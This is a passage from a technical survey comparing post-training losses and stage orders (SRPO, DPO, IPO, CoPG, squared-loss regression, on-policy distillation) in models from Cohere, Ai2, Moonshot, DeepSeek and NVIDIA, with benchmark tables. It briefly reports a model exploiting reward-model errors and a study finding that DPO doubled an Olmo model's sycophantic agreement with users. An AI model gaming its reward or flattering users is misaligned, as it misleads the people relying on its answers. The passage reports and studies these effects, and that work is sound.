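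Cohere compared several losses for ranked pairs. On instruction following, its own method, self-improving robust preference optimisation (SRPO), beat DPO, IPO and an older loss called SLiC. SRPO trains a model both to write answers and to revise them, aiming for answers that the model can't improve by revising. On safety, IPO and DPO performed about equally well, and Cohere used IPO to train its safety expert model. Cohere's researchers developed both SRPO and CoPG, so familiarity may have influenced these choices.

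After the final merge, Cohere trained the model on the best of four responses to each prompt, then alternated between SRPO on stored pairs and CoPG on two new responses per prompt. It reports that alternating helped prevent regressions and limit exploitation of the reward model's errors. In human evaluations against GPT-4o before and after this phase, the model's win rate rose from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts, from 41.4% to 51.4% on reasoning and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code.

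These gains are large, but it's hard to say how much CoPG contributed. The phase also included supervised training and SRPO, and was partly meant to repair damage from merging. CoPG is also an ordinary policy gradient when it trains on new samples from the current policy. The offline code expert is therefore better evidence that a direct loss can optimise scores at this scale, though Cohere doesn't compare it with an expert trained by DPO or GRPO on the same programs.

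### DPO before reinforcement learning

Ai2 releases its data and code as well as its weights, and *Olmo 3* reports scores after every training stage. The Olmo 3 Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, go through supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. Ai2's earlier Tülu 3 models followed the same sequence.

Ai2 built the DPO pairs for its Olmo Think models by always taking the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, without anyone judging the responses. It had found that further supervised training on the stronger model's reasoning made Olmo worse. The same reasoning became useful again when paired with clearly inferior responses, an approach called delta learning.

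These labels correspond to a definite sequence-level reward. Let p_L and p_S be the probabilities that the large and small Qwen models give a response. If one response comes from each model, the chance that y₁ is the large model's is

p_L(y₁)p_S(y₂) / [p_L(y₁)p_S(y₂) + p_L(y₂)p_S(y₁)] = σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where R(y) = log(p_L(y)/p_S(y))

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, so with unlimited pairs, an unrestricted policy and the standard DPO loss, training would reach the optimal policy for R. But R measures how much more typical a response is of the large model than of the small one, so it rewards any habit more common in the large model, good or bad.

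In practice, long passages from two such different models are easy to tell apart, so the labels are nearly certain and the target gaps are very large. As with hard labels, the result should depend heavily on when training stops. Ai2 did find early stopping important, and tuned dataset size along with the learning rate.

An outside study suggests that DPO can also teach models unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The model's DPO data included 125,000 delta-learning pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the judged pairs alone.

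The reinforcement-learning stage used about 105,000 prompts and several kinds of reward. Ai2 scored mathematics answers and compliance with precise instructions as 1 or 0, used a language-model judge to rate chat responses between 0 and 1, and ran programs against test cases. It dropped the KL penalty and reports that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. The stage therefore maximised expected reward rather than J, so the proofs about reaching π* don't apply to its objective.

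These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Think model. The last column is Olmo 3.1, for which Ai2 simply continued the same reinforcement-learning run.

| Benchmark | Supervised | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
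| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO accounted for most of the improvement in code and all of the improvement in chat. It slightly reduced the model's ability to follow precise instructions, which DPO's labels didn't measure. Reinforcement learning rewarded that ability directly and nearly doubled the model's score on it. The longer reinforcement learning run also erased DPO's entire gain on AlpacaEval, even though the rewards included a judge's chat ratings.

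Ai2 also tried reinforcement learning straight after supervised training, and found that it helped more when DPO came first. This is the most useful comparison of training stages in these reports because it suggests that the two methods can complement each other, though it doesn't show that DPO is necessary. The 2,300-step run was still improving when Ai2 ran out of computing time, so a long enough run without DPO might catch up.

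### Moonshot adopts a squared loss, then replaces it

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, and Moonshot trained it with a regression on sequence-level scores. For each prompt, the previous policy π_old generates K responses, and according to *Kimi K2*, training minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − R̄(x) − τ log(π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)))²

Here R̄ is the average reward of the K responses, and τ corresponds to beta. The loss resembles those of DRO and A*-PO, with R̄ in place of the constant β log Z. There was no DPO stage. The rewards included exact answers, unit tests and a judge that checked whether the source text supported the statements. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, the model compared pairs of its own responses against written criteria. Moonshot kept updating its judging on problems with checkable answers, so that its more subjective judgements would also improve.

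*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that using the average reward generally biases the loss. The bias can be small, however. Suppose the old policy answers a problem correctly half the time, the reward is 1 or 0, and τ is 1. The exact optimum raises the success rate to 73.1%, while minimising Moonshot's loss raises it to about 71.4%. The next round then starts from the improved policy.

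Moonshot nevertheless changed the loss for the next version. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a token-level policy gradient, with the group's average reward as the baseline and a separate penalty on the squared log-ratio of each token. If a token's probability has moved too far from its value under the old policy, that token's policy gradient becomes zero, whether the response was good or bad. Moonshot says it uses this limit because its training and text-generation software computed slightly different probabilities, which made the data more off-policy. It calls the limit essential for stability on long tasks that use tools.

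This problem especially affects losses on whole responses, because a consistent log-probability difference of only 0.001 per token adds up to 50 over 50,000 tokens, which training on the squared loss then pushes the model to correct. Tool use adds the problem of random tool outputs that Cao and colleagues identified. But Moonshot changed the tasks along with the loss, so its decision is only suggestive evidence against sequence-level regression.

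Reducing some of the rewards in *Kimi K2.5* to rankings would discard a lot of information. In image tasks, for example, the model received partial credit based on how much its marked region overlapped the correct one, how many edits its transcription needed, or how far off its count was.

Another reward can change during training, even for the same prompt and response. To shorten the model's reasoning, Moonshot alternated between ordinary training and a phase in which responses over a length limit earned nothing, but only if the model's average accuracy on that problem was already high enough. The same response could therefore earn 1 early in training and 0 later, so stored scores would go out of date. In a test on K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model, this method cut response length by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance.

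### Reinforcement learning and distillation in 2026

DeepSeek also trains separate experts, but combines them differently from Cohere. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each expert goes through supervised training and then GRPO with rewards for its domain. V4 replaces the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of the previous version, V3.2, with on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher gives them.

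The usual objective for on-policy distillation is closely related to J. It minimises KL(π ‖ π_T), where π_T is the teacher. If the reward is the teacher's implicit reward, β log(π_T/π_ref), then

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π_T)

So matching the teacher is the same as maximising J for that reward. If a specialist had reached π* for its original reward, a student that matched it would reach the same optimum. Like DPO, distillation uses an implicit reward, but the reward comes from a finished model and the student trains on new samples.

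*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps the sequence of supervised training, reinforcement learning and distillation, with no new algorithms. It attributes essentially all of its gains to larger and more varied sets of tasks, training environments and automatic checks. The optimisation method stayed the same, so it can't explain those gains, but a different method might have done better.

NVIDIA used different sequences of training stages for models it released at about the same time. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it used supervised training, then reinforcement learning on many checkable tasks, then reinforcement learning on software engineering, and finally RLHF. It trained on the software tasks separately because their long, slow attempts would have delayed everything else.

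*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* instead uses a direct preference method before its reinforcement-learning stages. NVIDIA generated candidate answers to image questions and labelled each one right or wrong. It then combined DPO with a loss that trains on single labelled responses. DPO suits this data because replacing rewards with a ranking loses the least information when answers are either right or wrong.

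By October 2026, NVIDIA had moved RLHF before training on complete tool-use tasks in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). The RLHF stage used a reward model that writes out its assessment, and the later stages used GRPO. Training with a simulated tool server raised the model's score on the 500 public tasks of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use test, from about 48 to 56. With further training, the model continued to cover more of each task, but its official score, which counts a task only above a threshold, did not improve. NVIDIA leaves open whether a longer run would have raised that score.
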